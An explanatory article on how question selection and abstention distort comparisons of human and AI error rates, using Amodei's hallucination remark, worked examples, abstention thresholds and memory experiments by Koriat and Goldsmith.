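# Question selection bias when comparing human and model error rates

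## What is being compared when people and models are said to err

Question selection bias distorts a comparison of error rates when the two parties have answered different questions, because each party's rate then reflects the questions as well as the party's ability. Comparisons between people and AI models are especially prone to it. People mostly answer questions that they chose, that someone chose them for, or that they feel able to answer, while a model being tested is usually given every question in a set. A person's record therefore tends to leave out the questions on which that person would have done worst. The bias can also make people look worse than they are. A specialist who spends the day on hard cases referred by colleagues can seem error-prone compared with a model tested on easy questions.

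One well-known comparison comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. On 22 May 2025, at a press briefing during Anthropic's first developer event, held in San Francisco, a reporter asked him about hallucination, the tendency of AI models to present false or invented information as fact. Amodei said he suspected that "AI models probably hallucinate less than humans", though in more surprising ways (Business Today, *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now*, 2025). He qualified this by saying that "it really depends how you measure it" (Gülen, *AI might be hallucinating less than humans do*, 2025).

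Zeff (2025) reported Amodei's remark for TechCrunch in *Anthropic CEO Claims AI Models Hallucinate Less Than Humans*. The remark is hard to check, Zeff explained, because most hallucination benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with an agreed way of marking the answers) compare models only with each other. TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions from 2021, is an exception because people were tested on it too. According to Copper Sun's *AI hallucination is structural* (2026), people answered 94 percent of the questions correctly and the best model tested at the time answered 58 percent, but those models are long out of date. Amodei supported his claim with the general observation that people in many fields make mistakes all the time. Business Today also described internal tests in which Claude 3.5 had beaten people on factual quizzes. That passage is not safe to rely on, because it places part of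 the account at the VivaTech fair in Paris, and the 2025 fair took place in June, after the article came out.

The remark riled some experts, TechRound reported. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had recently named hallucinations and factual errors as significant limitations of current systems, and Zeff pointed out that Claude had invented citations in a legal document. As an example of human error, wendywee's *Can't help hallucinating* describes a friend who insisted on having heard that the writer, who has two brothers, had three. These examples show that both people and models make mistakes, but an error rate can't be calculated from them, because nobody counted the statements the friend got right or the ones the friend decided not to make.

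Two claims from 2026 also lack a human error rate for comparison. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, published in May, warned that models may hallucinate less but still state their remaining errors confidently. Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) reported a September study by Saturn, a British financial technology firm. The 57 percent rate would look bad if human advisers got 20 percent of the same questions wrong, but rather good if they got 70 percent wrong.

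In the other direction, the comparison now serves mainly as a premise. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that Amodei wants to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI when it far surpasses human intelligence. As Mills describes the argument, refusing becomes irrational once AI demonstrably does better than any person, and supporters cite safety statistics for self-driving cars. Amodei objected to the report. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, and says he distinguishes AI that governs society from AI that completes a task such as driving. Even the narrower position requires evidence that AI does the task better, which for cars means comparing people and machines on similar roads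 in similar weather.

### What counts as an error

*Hallucination* is the usual word in this debate, but it is narrower than *error*. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a theoretical analysis, treats hallucinations as one kind of language model error, the plausible falsehood. The Saturn figure covers more. Chen (2026), in *Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time*, describes it as the share of answers that were incorrect or incomplete, and an answer that leaves out a tax exemption may contain no falsehood. Comparing that 57 percent with a count of false statements by human advisers would therefore mean comparing two different things, even if the questions were the same.

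People and models also make different kinds of mistakes, which helps make Amodei's phrase about surprising ways concrete. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) sorted errors in Japanese text into types and then looked for the same types among model hallucinations. It examined 245 wrong model answers to knowledge questions from a Japanese version of TruthfulQA, and 375 wrong answers involving numbers from a second collection, whose makers had deliberately induced the hallucinations. Only one of these cases fell into the categories the study identifies as typical of human writing: a wrongly converted Japanese character, a number with the wrong count of digits, or a mistaken unit or period. The models tended to swap one name for another of the same type, such as one former prime minister for another. A plausible wrong name is harder for readers to notice than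 a stray zero, which they can often spot.

Another difference is that the human errors occurred in text people had chosen to write, while the errors from the Japanese TruthfulQA occurred in replies to questions somebody else had set. The study is good evidence about kinds of error, but it cannot settle whether people or models err more often.

### Who chooses the questions

The questions people are asked depend on their occupation. A pharmacist in a small town gets many questions about doses and side effects and very few about roof timbers or case law. Referrals narrow the questions further. A family doctor treats ordinary chest infections but sends a patient with an unusual heart murmur to a cardiologist, who therefore sees harder heart cases than the family doctor does. Interests have a similar effect outside work, since people tend to ask football questions of those who follow it.

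A person who is asked a question decides whether to answer it. An unsure pharmacist can call a colleague, send the customer to a hospital or say "I don't know". Declining to answer is called *abstention*. Much of what people say is unprompted, and then they choose both the subject and the claim. Everyday impressions of how often people are wrong therefore come from the questions they chose to answer and the claims they chose to make.

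A benchmark removes most of the selection that normally matches questions to people who can answer them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that three popular language models were asked for the title of the computer scientist Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. In ordinary life that question would go to Kalai, or perhaps a university librarian. Almost anyone else would admit to not knowing. A passer-by who did so would make no error, despite knowing no more about the dissertation than the models did.

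Circumstances determine which questions reach a person, the person decides which to answer, and the researcher decides which to include in a test. For people and models alike, a test directly measures error only on the questions it contains. Any wider claim is about a *question pool*, the full set of questions the claim covers, and the test has to represent that pool. Amodei did not specify a pool in his remark. Taken literally, the remark covers everything that people and models assert, and no benchmark samples that.

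The Saturn study shows how a researcher's choice of questions affects the error rate. Chen reports that the firm put 121 questions to 18 models, and that 57 percent of all answers were incorrect or incomplete, compared with 88 percent of answers to the complex queries. A different mix of simple and complex questions would have produced a different overall rate from the same models. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, shows that subject matter also affects the rate. On coding questions, every model hallucinated least when the language was Python, and the researchers suggest that models may hallucinate more where knowledge is niche. The researchers had a language model write the follow-up questions, so they did not choose every question themselves.

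Researchers choose the marking rule along with the questions. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a set of deliberately easy problems that are each put to a model repeatedly. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, gives results under two rules. When one right try was enough, the top twelve models scored between 99.3 and 100 percent. When every try had to be right, the best model scored 92.4 percent, so it got about one easy question in thirteen wrong at least once. People seldom face the stricter rule, since few examiners ask a candidate the same question repeatedly.

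People have more choice than models about which questions to answer, but the difference is one of degree. Current models also decline some questions, at rates that depend on the model and its instructions, and people can't decline any in an exam that requires an answer to every question. A fair comparison has to establish how much choice each had.

### Two error rates from the same ten questions

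Suppose someone writes ten questions about European history and asks a neighbour and a language model all ten. Both may decline any question, a procedure called *free report*. The neighbour answers four, gets three right and one wrong, and says "I don't know" to the other six. The model answers nine, gets seven right and two wrong, and declines one.

*Coverage* is the share of questions that receive an answer, which is 40 percent for the neighbour and 90 percent for the model. *Error per question asked* is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions asked, and *error per answer given* is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions answered.

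Now suppose the questioner requires an answer to every question, even if it is a guess. This is called *forced report*. The neighbour guesses on the six remaining questions and gets two right. The model guesses on its one remaining question and gets it wrong.

| | Answered | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Error per question asked | Error per answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour, free report | 4 | 3 | 1 | 40% | 10% | 25% |
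| Model, free report | 9 | 7 | 2 | 90% | 20% | 22% |
| Neighbour, forced report | 10 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Model, forced report | 10 | 7 | 3 | 100% | 30% | 30% |

Whether the model errs less than the neighbour depends on how error is measured. Under free report, the neighbour has the lower error rate per question asked, at 10 percent against the model's 20, but the model has a slightly lower error rate per answer given. Under forced report, the model does much better, and its error rates per question and per answer are the same, as are the neighbour's, because neither abstains. All of these figures come from the same two parties and the same ten questions, so Amodei's qualification about measurement matters a good deal.

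A simple equation connects the two rates:

error per question asked = coverage × error per answer given

Under free report, the neighbour's error per question asked is 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10. This is low in large part because the neighbour declined to answer many of the questions. Someone who declined all ten would score zero on this measure, and their error per answer given would be undefined because there would be no answers to divide by.

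The rates suit different everyday questions. Someone who has just heard an answer wants to know whether to trust it, and the relevant figure is error per answer given: one in four of the neighbour's answers was wrong. Someone who has yet to ask wants to know whether they will get a right answer. For them, error per question asked is the starting point, but under free report they also need coverage, because an "I don't know" leaves them without a right answer too. Coverage minus error per question asked gives the chance of a right answer, which is 30 percent from the neighbour and 70 percent from the model. Wrong answers and admissions of ignorance may have very different consequences, because a neighbour who admits ignorance sends the asker to look elsewhere, whereas a wrong answer may end the search.

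Casual claims that models are "hallucinating more" often fail to separate a count of errors from a rate. In Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025), an executive named Sanders argues that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 will hallucinate more because it takes "more swings at the plate". Sanders was talking about repeated guesses at a single problem, but the point also applies to the number of questions a model attempts. A model that attempts more of the questions it is asked will usually give more wrong answers, which raises its error rate per question asked. Its error rate per answer given may rise, fall or stay the same, depending on how accurately it answers the additional questions.

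It is not always clear which denominator a published error rate uses. *FactNet* (2026), which tested models on 2,000 facts, defines its hallucination rate as the percentage of incorrect responses among the queries that a model did not refuse, which is error per answer given. It lists refusals separately, at 2.8 percent for the older model GPT-4o, so a reader can multiply the hallucination rate by the remaining 97.2 percent to get error per question asked. The two rates are almost equal when there are so few refusals, but they would be far apart for a person who answers four questions in ten. A human error rate cannot be converted from one to the other without the share of questions answered.

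## How a choice of questions changes an error rate

Knowing how many questions a person answered still leaves open which ones they were, and that can matter more than the number. Write P for probability, W for a wrong answer, F for a question that reached the person and A for one the person chose to answer. The usual comparison is then between

P(W | F and A) for the person, and P(W) over the whole pool for the model.

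The vertical bar means "given that". The two conditions after it can raise or lower the human error rate even when the person's knowledge stays the same.

### A worked example

Suppose an invented pool of 100 questions has 60 easy ones and 40 hard ones. The person errs on 10 percent of easy questions and 60 percent of hard ones. The model errs on 8 percent and 50 percent, so it is somewhat better at both. The model answers the whole pool, while the person answers 50 easy questions and only 5 hard ones. For now, we assume the person picks at random within each class.

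| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in the pool | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Person's error rate | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Model's error rate | 8% | 50% | 24.8% |
| Questions the person answers | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| Person's errors on those | 5 | 3 | 8 (14.5%) |
| Model's expected errors on those | 4 | 2.5 | 6.5 (11.8%) |

The raw error rates are 14.5 percent for the person and 24.8 percent for the model, which makes the model look far less reliable. But on the 55 questions the person answered, the model would err only 11.8 percent of the time. If the person had to answer all 100 questions, they would err on 30 percent. The model therefore has the lower error rate whether both answer those 55 questions or all 100.

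This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which pooling subgroups reverses a difference that holds within every one of them. It can happen here because hard questions produce more errors than easy ones and make up 40 percent of the model's set but only 9 percent of the person's. With these error rates, the person would look better than the model until hard questions reached about 30 percent of the person's answers.

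### Dividing the gap between ability and question mix

Demographers and economists have a standard method for dividing such a gap. Evelyn Kitagawa published it in 1955 for differences between population rates, and Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately applied a regression version to wage gaps in 1973. The method adds a middle figure that shares one feature with each side, here the 11.8 percent, which combines the model's ability with the person's mix of questions.

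The raw gap between the model's error rate and the person's is 24.8 − 14.5 = 10.3 percentage points. Going from the person's rate to the middle figure changes only who is answering, so the part due to ability is 11.8 − 14.5 = −2.7 points. Going from the middle figure to the model's rate changes only the questions, so the part due to question mix is 24.8 − 11.8 = +13.0 points. The model has the higher raw error rate because its questions were harder, even though it makes fewer errors than the person on the same mix of questions.

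The split depends on the choice of middle figure. An analyst who instead used the person's 30 percent on the whole pool would get −5.2 points for ability and +15.5 for question mix. Kitagawa's own version averages the two, giving about −4 and +14. The ability component is negative in all three versions, but its size nearly doubles from the first to the second, because the model's advantage is larger on hard questions and the whole pool contains more of them. The first version is better for someone interested in the questions the person actually takes on.

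This is the simplest form of *difficulty adjustment*, a statistical correction for differences in the difficulty of the questions two parties answered. It depends on sorting the questions sensibly by difficulty. If people sorted them by what they find hard, the classes may be a poor match for the model's errors, in which case some of the difference in question mix will be counted as a difference in ability.

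### When the person skips the worst questions

The assumption that the person chose at random within each class is probably wrong, because people tend to skip a hard history question when they don't know that particular answer. Suppose the person would have erred on 3 of the 10 easy questions left blank and on 28 of the 35 hard ones. The forced error rate is then (8 + 3 + 28) / 100 = 39 percent, compared with 30 percent under the random assumption. Both cases produce the same record of 55 answers, 8 of them wrong.

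Choosing which questions to answer can also raise a person's error rate. Someone who holds a popular misconception may answer confidently and be wrong, and decline questions on which their first hunch would have been right.

The statistician Donald Rubin set out the standard terms for this problem in 1976. Data are *missing completely at random* if the blanks are like a random draw from all the questions. They are *missing at random* if the blanks differ from the answers only in ways that recorded features explain, such as the labels "easy" and "hard" in the worked example. They are *missing not at random* if the chance of a blank depends on the unseen answer even among questions with the same recorded features. The person who skips whatever they don't know within each class produces data that are missing not at random, and reweighting the classes cannot correct the resulting bias.

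Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, apply Rubin's framework to machine systems that may decline to answer. In their example, two image recognition services each have a free version that declines some pictures and a paid version that doesn't. A customer who has tried only the free versions wants to know which paid version is better. The customer needs each system's *counterfactual score*, its expected performance had it not been allowed to abstain. For a person or model answering questions, this is expected performance under forced report.

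They show that an evaluator can recover this score from the answers alone if two conditions hold. First, the data must be missing at random given the full input. This follows if the test material is independent of the training material, because the system has no access to the answer key when it answers or declines. Second, the system must have some chance of answering every input. If it always declines a certain kind of picture, the evaluator has no data on how it would perform on those pictures, and its performance there could be arbitrarily bad.

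Human records usually fail one of these two conditions. An analyst who knows only that a question was hard doesn't know whether the person knew the relevant fact, which affects both whether they answer and what they answer. Comparing answers question by question doesn't help much, because a pharmacist who never answers questions about case law leaves no data on that subject. Pooling many people's answers brings back the first problem, since those who answer a given question are disproportionately those who know the answer.

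The forced score isn't always the right one to use, either. If a declined question goes to someone better qualified, withholding a bad answer does no harm. For this reason, a 2017 measure by Condessa and colleagues, which Choe and colleagues discuss, gives credit both for right answers and for declining questions that would have been answered wrongly. In the earlier example of ten history questions, the neighbour scores 7 out of 10, for three right answers and four declined questions that were later guessed wrong. The language model scores 8, for seven right answers and one declined question that it would have got wrong.

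### The range of possible answers

Charles Manski, an econometrician, argued from around 1990 that analysts should first work out what the data imply without any assumption about the missing part. In the worked example, the person made 8 errors in 55 answers and left 45 blanks. Their forced error rate is therefore between 8 percent, if every blank would have been right, and 53 percent, if every blank would have been wrong. The model's 24.8 percent falls within that range, so the record does not determine whether the person or the model would make fewer errors on the whole pool.

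The lower bound is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions asked, and the upper bound adds the share of questions left unanswered. The width of the range is therefore 1 minus coverage, whatever the person's ability. The neighbour left six of ten questions blank and had a range of 10 to 70 percent, and the language model left one blank and had a range of 20 to 30 percent. Under forced report, their error rates were 50 and 30 percent, but nobody could have worked out that ranking from the free answers alone.

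Assumptions about the blanks narrow the range. The person and the model would tie if the person erred on about 37 percent of the 45 blanks. If the person would have done no better on the blanks overall than on the questions they answered, at least 14.5 percent of the blanks would have been wrong. The lower bound on the person's error rate then rises from 8 to 14.5 percent, which is still below the model's rate. If the same assumption holds within each class, the person would have erred on at least 10 percent of the skipped easy questions and at least 60 percent of the skipped hard ones. The lower bound then rises to 30 percent, which is above the model's rate.

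The second assumption is reasonable for people who can roughly tell when they are guessing, and experiments that compare forced and free report generally find that people can. The 60 percent figure is the weak point, because in a real study it would come from the five hard questions the person answered, and three errors in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. Selection leaves the least evidence about the questions that most affect the comparison. Researchers can sometimes get more evidence from records in which chance sent similar cases to stricter or more lenient decision-makers.

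### Where the answering threshold comes from

A person's reasons for declining depend largely on what a mistake costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses L points. Someone who has probability p of being right can expect

p − L(1 − p)

points from answering. Answering is better than abstaining when this is greater than zero, that is, when p is greater than L(1 − p). Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L, and so

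p > L / (1 + L).

The right-hand side is the *answering threshold*, t. Answering raises the expected score only if the probability of being right is above t. With no penalty the threshold is 0, so any guess is worth making. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75 and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. In the worked example, where the person is right on 90 percent of easy questions and 40 percent of hard ones, even a penalty of 1 would lead a sensible person to answer most of the easy questions and only the hard ones they knew.

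Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that penalizing wrong answers can have the same strategic effect as rewarding abstentions. If "I don't know" earns 75 percent of the credit for a right answer, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75 percent. They propose stating the scoring rule in the question, because a model cannot adjust to a penalty it isn't told about. Most popular benchmarks give abstentions no credit, which makes guessing the best policy.

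A pharmacist who gives a wrong dose may harm a patient and lose a licence, so the penalty for an error might be hundreds of times the benefit of a prompt answer. Even a penalty of 99 times the benefit puts the confidence threshold for answering at 0.99, while a benchmark with no penalty puts it at 0. Comparing the pharmacist's error rate at work with a model's error rate on the benchmark therefore compares two thresholds as well as two sets of questions.

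The rule is much older than language models. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best policy for a pattern recognition system that may reject an input. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a form in which the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a rejection, so the system should answer only if its probability of being right exceeds 1 − c. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) relates the threshold to a more general ratio, the extra penalty for rejecting rather than being right divided by the extra penalty for erring rather than being right. With the points used above, these extra penalties are 1 and 1 + L, so the highest acceptable chance of error is 1/(1 + L) and the lowest acceptable chance of being right is again L/(1 + L).

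To follow the rule, one only needs to know whether the probability of being right is above or below the threshold. If c is 0.2, a system that is 88 percent likely to be right and one that is 96 percent likely should both answer. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reviews earlier work by Fumera and colleagues, which found that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are significantly off. Someone who feels 90 percent sure but is right 60 percent of the time will answer when the threshold is 0.75, and will lose 0.6 points per question on average.

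Language models follow such thresholds only loosely. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimated the threshold that Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, used in 1,000 trials where the researchers specified none. The model tended to abstain when its confidence fell below 38.6 percent. If its confidence matched its real chance of being right, that threshold would suit a penalty for wrong answers of about 0.63 times the value of a right answer. When the researchers did state a threshold, one more percentage point of confidence offset a rise of only about 0.66 points in the threshold.

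Smaller models can be even less responsive to the stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose, though at 0.75 and 0.9 each would have scored higher by abstaining every time. A model's coverage in a given test and its error per answer given therefore depend partly on the prompt.

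### Error as a function of coverage

Each threshold gives one level of coverage and one error rate per answer. Raising the threshold from 0 towards 1 traces a curve of these pairs, and a published error rate is one point on it.

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines coverage and risk formally. A system consists of a function f, which produces an answer to question x, and a function g(x) between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the system gives that answer instead of declining. *Coverage* is the average of g over the pool of questions. *Risk* is the average loss on the accepted questions, E[loss × g] / coverage. If each wrong answer counts as 1 and each right answer as 0, risk is the error rate among the answers given. Researchers call this set-up *selective prediction* or *selective classification*.

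*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives a clear example of an error rate falling as a system answers fewer questions. A language model solved school mathematics problems, and a second model scored how likely each solution was to be right. When the system answered every problem, it got 14.1 percent wrong. When the researchers withheld the 30 percent of answers with the lowest scores, the error rate on the rest fell to 2.7 percent, and when they withheld half, it fell to 1.5 percent. The model is long out of date, but the example still shows how large the effect of selection can be, because the error rate fell by a factor of nine without the system solving any additional problems.

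Most of the gain also came from the first answers withheld. Out of every 100 problems, the first 30 answers withheld contained about 12 errors, while the next 20 contained only about one. Chow's theory predicts this flattening. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), a physics paper that restates Chow's result, shows that under the best rule the slope of the trade-off between errors and rejections equals the penalty for a rejection. This is because the next questions to be rejected are those the system has a probability of exactly t of answering correctly. Avoiding one more error therefore requires declining four more such questions at a threshold of 0.75 and ten more at 0.9.

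Reaching an error rate of zero can therefore require declining a very large share of the questions. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, for a common family of classifiers, a learner can in some cases guarantee no errors only by declining everything. Organisations may find it easier to set an acceptable error rate than a penalty for each mistake. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes the corresponding goal of answering as many questions as possible while keeping the error rate on those answers below a target.

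How steeply the curve falls depends on *monitoring*, the ability to tell one's own right answers from one's wrong ones. A person with no monitoring declines questions at random, which doesn't change the error rate per answer but does lower the error rate per question asked. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note this effect on the usual hallucination rate in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. To show how much the two measures can differ, they compare a model that answers 5 percent of questions and gets 99 percent of those right with one that answers 80 percent and gets 90 percent right. Per question asked, the first hallucinates on 0.05 percent and the second on 8 percent, yet the second might do just as well as the first if it gave only its most confident 5 percent of answers.

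They recommend comparing systems at *matched coverage* and splitting any remaining difference into better answers and better choices about what to withhold. Training models to abstain lowered the error rate at a given coverage compared with filtering the original model's answers by confidence. When the confidence measure was strong, about 84 percent of the withheld answers would have been wrong under either method, so nearly all of the advantage came from better answers.

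Matched coverage differs from *matched questions*, a design in which people and models answer the same questions under the same rules. Suppose the model in the worked example could recognise easy questions perfectly and answered 55 of them. Its error rate would be 8 percent, compared with 14.5 percent for the person at the same coverage and 11.8 percent for the model on the person's 55 questions. Of the model's two error rates, only the 8 percent reflects how well it chooses questions. A person's ordinary record usually supplies only one point on the curve, so the researcher has to match the model's coverage to the person's or persuade the person to answer more questions.

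### Which side the selection favours

Selection makes people look better relative to a model in several common situations:

- The person may decline and the model must answer everything, as in the worked example.
- Other people send the person only questions that suit them. A pharmacist's record contains no mistakes about roof timbers.
- The analyst drops the person's blanks from the count but marks the model's abstentions as errors.
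- Users look up simple matters themselves and bring the model what has defeated them, so that a record of the model's everyday use contains unusually hard questions.

Other situations favour the model:

- The person is a specialist who receives difficult cases by referral.
- The model handles routine cases and passes on the rest. *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees* describes such a division of work in medicine, with the algorithm guiding "easy" cases and appealing to a human expert in the difficult ones.
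- The model may decline, while the person sits an exam that requires an answer to every question.
- The test contains public questions that the model met in training, which makes them easier for the model than new questions from the same pool.

Referral can have as large an effect as abstention. Suppose a specialist is better than the model on both the easy and the hard questions in the worked example, with error rates of 5 percent and 40 percent. If colleagues refer all 40 hard questions and 4 of the easy ones, the specialist's error rate is 36.8 percent. The specialist appears much worse than the model, which has an error rate of 24.8 percent over the whole pool, but the model would err on 46.2 percent of the referred questions.

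Several kinds of selection can affect the same error rate. A radiologist may receive the hardest scans in a hospital, which raises the error rate, and may ask for a second opinion on the most doubtful of them, which lowers it. The direction of the net bias depends on how many scans of each kind there were and how often the radiologist deferred, which cannot be determined from the error rate alone.

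## Experiments that force people to answer or let them decline

An ordinary record of a person's answers can't show how they would have done on the questions they declined. To find out, memory researchers ask the same people the same questions twice, once requiring an answer to every question (forced report) and once letting them decline (free report). The forced answers show what each person would have said on the questions they left blank when allowed to decline.

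### How people decide whether to answer

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, give the standard account of how people decide whether to answer. They divide the process into three steps. In retrieval, a person finds the best candidate answer they can, even if it is only a wild guess. In monitoring, they estimate the probability that the candidate is right. In control, they compare this estimate with a threshold and give the answer only if the estimate is high enough. The threshold depends on the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one, as in the derivation in the previous section.

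When people must answer every question (forced report), their scores measure only how well they retrieve answers from memory. When they can decline (free report), the results also depend on how well they judge whether their answers are right, how closely they follow those judgments, and how confident they need to be before answering. Two people with the same forced-report score can therefore have very different error rates in conversation.

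*The Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy and Informativeness* (Goldsmith and Koriat, 2008) gives the example of a witness who was shown 25 items and reports 12, of which 10 are right. Psychologists call the share of all items the witness recalled correctly memory *quantity* (10 of 25, or 40 percent) and the share of reported items that are right *accuracy* (10 of 12, or 83 percent). Accuracy is 100 percent minus the error rate per answer given.

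Koriat and Goldsmith simulated how declining to answer affects accuracy and the number of right answers. The simulated person's candidate answers are right half the time, and their confidence is spread evenly over eleven levels from 0 to 100 percent. The person is perfectly *calibrated*, so 70 percent of the answers rated 70 percent likely are right. If the person answers only when at least 50 percent confident, the share of given answers that are right rises from 50 to 75 percent, while the share of all questions answered correctly falls from 50 to 41 percent. With a threshold of 90 percent, 95 percent of the given answers are right, but only 17 percent of all questions are answered correctly. Raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent therefore adds less accuracy than introducing the 50 percent threshold did, and loses more right answers.

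Calibration alone doesn't make declining useful. Someone who rates every answer 50 percent likely and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which answers to withhold. At the other extreme, someone who knows exactly which answers are right can withhold every wrong one and keep every right one.

### The same sixty questions, forced and free

To test the account, Koriat and Goldsmith gave 71 Haifa undergraduates 60 general-knowledge questions, such as the name of the first emperor of Rome. Of these students, 36 had to produce each answer themselves (recall), and the other 35 chose from five options (recognition). Every student first answered all the questions, guessing if necessary, and rated the probability that each answer was right.

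The students then took the same test again and could skip any question. Under the moderate penalty, a right answer earned one shekel, then about 50 US cents, and a wrong answer cost one shekel. Under the high penalty, a wrong answer cost ten shekels. Skipping a question neither earned nor cost anything, and no student could end up owing money.

| | Coverage | Right per question asked | Error per question asked | Error per answer given |
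|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, forced | 100% | 46.7% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Recall, free, moderate penalty | 50% | 38.0% | about 12% | 23.6% |
| Recall, free, high penalty | 43% | 38.5% | about 5% | 11.9% |
| Recognition, forced | 100% | 63.5% | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| Recognition, free, moderate penalty | 55% | 47.3% | about 9% | 15.6% |
| Recognition, free, high penalty | 47% | 43.6% | about 4% | 8.9% |

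In recall, 46.7 percent of the forced answers were right. Of the answers students chose to give, 76.4 percent were right under the moderate penalty and 88.1 percent under the high one. This improvement came almost entirely from students leaving out answers they doubted, since only 1.1 percent of answers changed between the two rounds. On average, students had rated the answers they later gave 89 percent likely to be right, and the ones they withheld 29 percent. A single confidence threshold for each student accounted for 92 percent of the decisions to answer or skip.

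The students raised their thresholds when the penalty for errors was higher, but by less than they should have under the payment rule. Their estimated thresholds averaged 0.61 under the moderate penalty and 0.84 under the high one, while the best thresholds were 0.50 and 0.91.

In recall, right answers per question asked were about 38 percent under both penalties, but this comparison understates the effect of the higher penalty because the students who faced it had known more to begin with. Across recall and recognition together, they got 57.3 percent right in the forced round, compared with 52.5 percent for the other students. When Koriat and Goldsmith adjusted for this difference, right answers per question asked were 44.6 percent under the moderate penalty and 39.1 percent under the high one.

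Coverage also depended on the procedure. An earlier experiment by Koriat and Goldsmith, published in 1994, used the same questions and the same moderate penalty but had no forced round first. Students answered 63 percent of the recall questions and 80 percent of the recognition questions, compared with 50 and 55 percent in the later experiment. Koriat and Goldsmith suggest that a forced round makes people more selective afterwards. A person's coverage in one test is therefore a poor guide to their coverage in another, much as a language model's coverage varies with its prompt.

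### A model that errs on 35 percent of everything

Suppose a language model answers all 60 recall questions and gets 35 percent of them wrong, and 35 percent of any subset. When the students have to answer every question, they get 53.3 percent wrong, and the model is clearly better. When they may decline, 23.6 or 11.9 percent of their answers are wrong, depending on the penalty, and the model is clearly worse. If the model also had a 35 percent error rate in recognition, it would be only slightly better than students who had to answer everything, who got 36.5 percent wrong, and much worse than students who could decline.

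Comparing the model and the students on the same questions doesn't show which is more accurate if the students chose the questions. On the half they chose to answer under the moderate penalty, the students get about 24 percent wrong and the model gets 35 percent wrong. On the half they skipped, the students get more than 80 percent wrong when forced to answer, while the model still gets 35 percent wrong. The students do better on the first half because they picked questions they knew the answers to. If the model had picked its own best 30 questions, it might have had an error rate well below 24 percent, depending on how well it can tell which of its answers are right.

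Under the moderate penalty, an error costs as much as a right answer earns. If the payment rule covered all 60 questions, the model would earn 39 shekels for right answers and lose 21 for wrong ones, for a total of 18. The students would earn about 23 and lose about 7, for a total of 16. Under the high penalty, which is ten times as large, the model would lose 171 shekels overall and the students about 8, so both would have done better to answer no questions.

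Psychologists made a similar mistake when comparing recall and recognition tests. Eyewitness researchers trusted free accounts more than answers to direct questions, whereas laboratory researchers found that people did better at recognition than at recall. Koriat and Goldsmith pointed out that recall tests usually let people leave things out and recognition tests usually don't. Their 1994 experiments added the two missing combinations, forced recall and free recognition. When people could decline to answer in both formats, virtually the same share of their answers was correct. The option to decline had made recall look more accurate than recognition, and it can make people look more accurate than models in the same way.

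### When people can't tell what they know

Declining helps only if people can recognise their doubtful answers. In a second experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith gave 30 students 90 recall questions, including 30 standard ones and 30 "deceptive" ones that tend to prompt confident wrong answers. For example, many people asked who composed the "Unfinished Symphony" say Mozart or Beethoven instead of Schubert. The students answered under both forced and free report, with the moderate penalty in the free round. Half did the free round first.

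On the standard questions, students were right on 27.9 percent of forced answers and 75.0 percent of free ones. On the deceptive questions, the figures were 11.8 and 21.0 percent. Even when students could skip deceptive questions, the share of their answers that were right was far below the 50 percent they needed to break even.

The students used much the same confidence threshold for answering both kinds of question, but their confidence in the deceptive answers was almost useless as a guide to accuracy. It averaged 32 percent when only 12 percent were right. The deceptive questions were also harder, so Koriat and Goldsmith mixed standard questions with some very difficult ones to make a set with a similar score when every question had to be answered, 11.2 percent. When declining was allowed on that set, 63.0 percent of the answers given were right. The difficulty of the deceptive questions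 therefore couldn't explain the result, and poor monitoring had removed most of the benefit of declining.

The model that gets 35 percent of every kind of question wrong would have a lower error rate than these students on the deceptive questions, whether or not the students could decline to answer. A researcher could make people look unreliable by choosing questions about popular misconceptions, and letting people decline would do little to prevent this.

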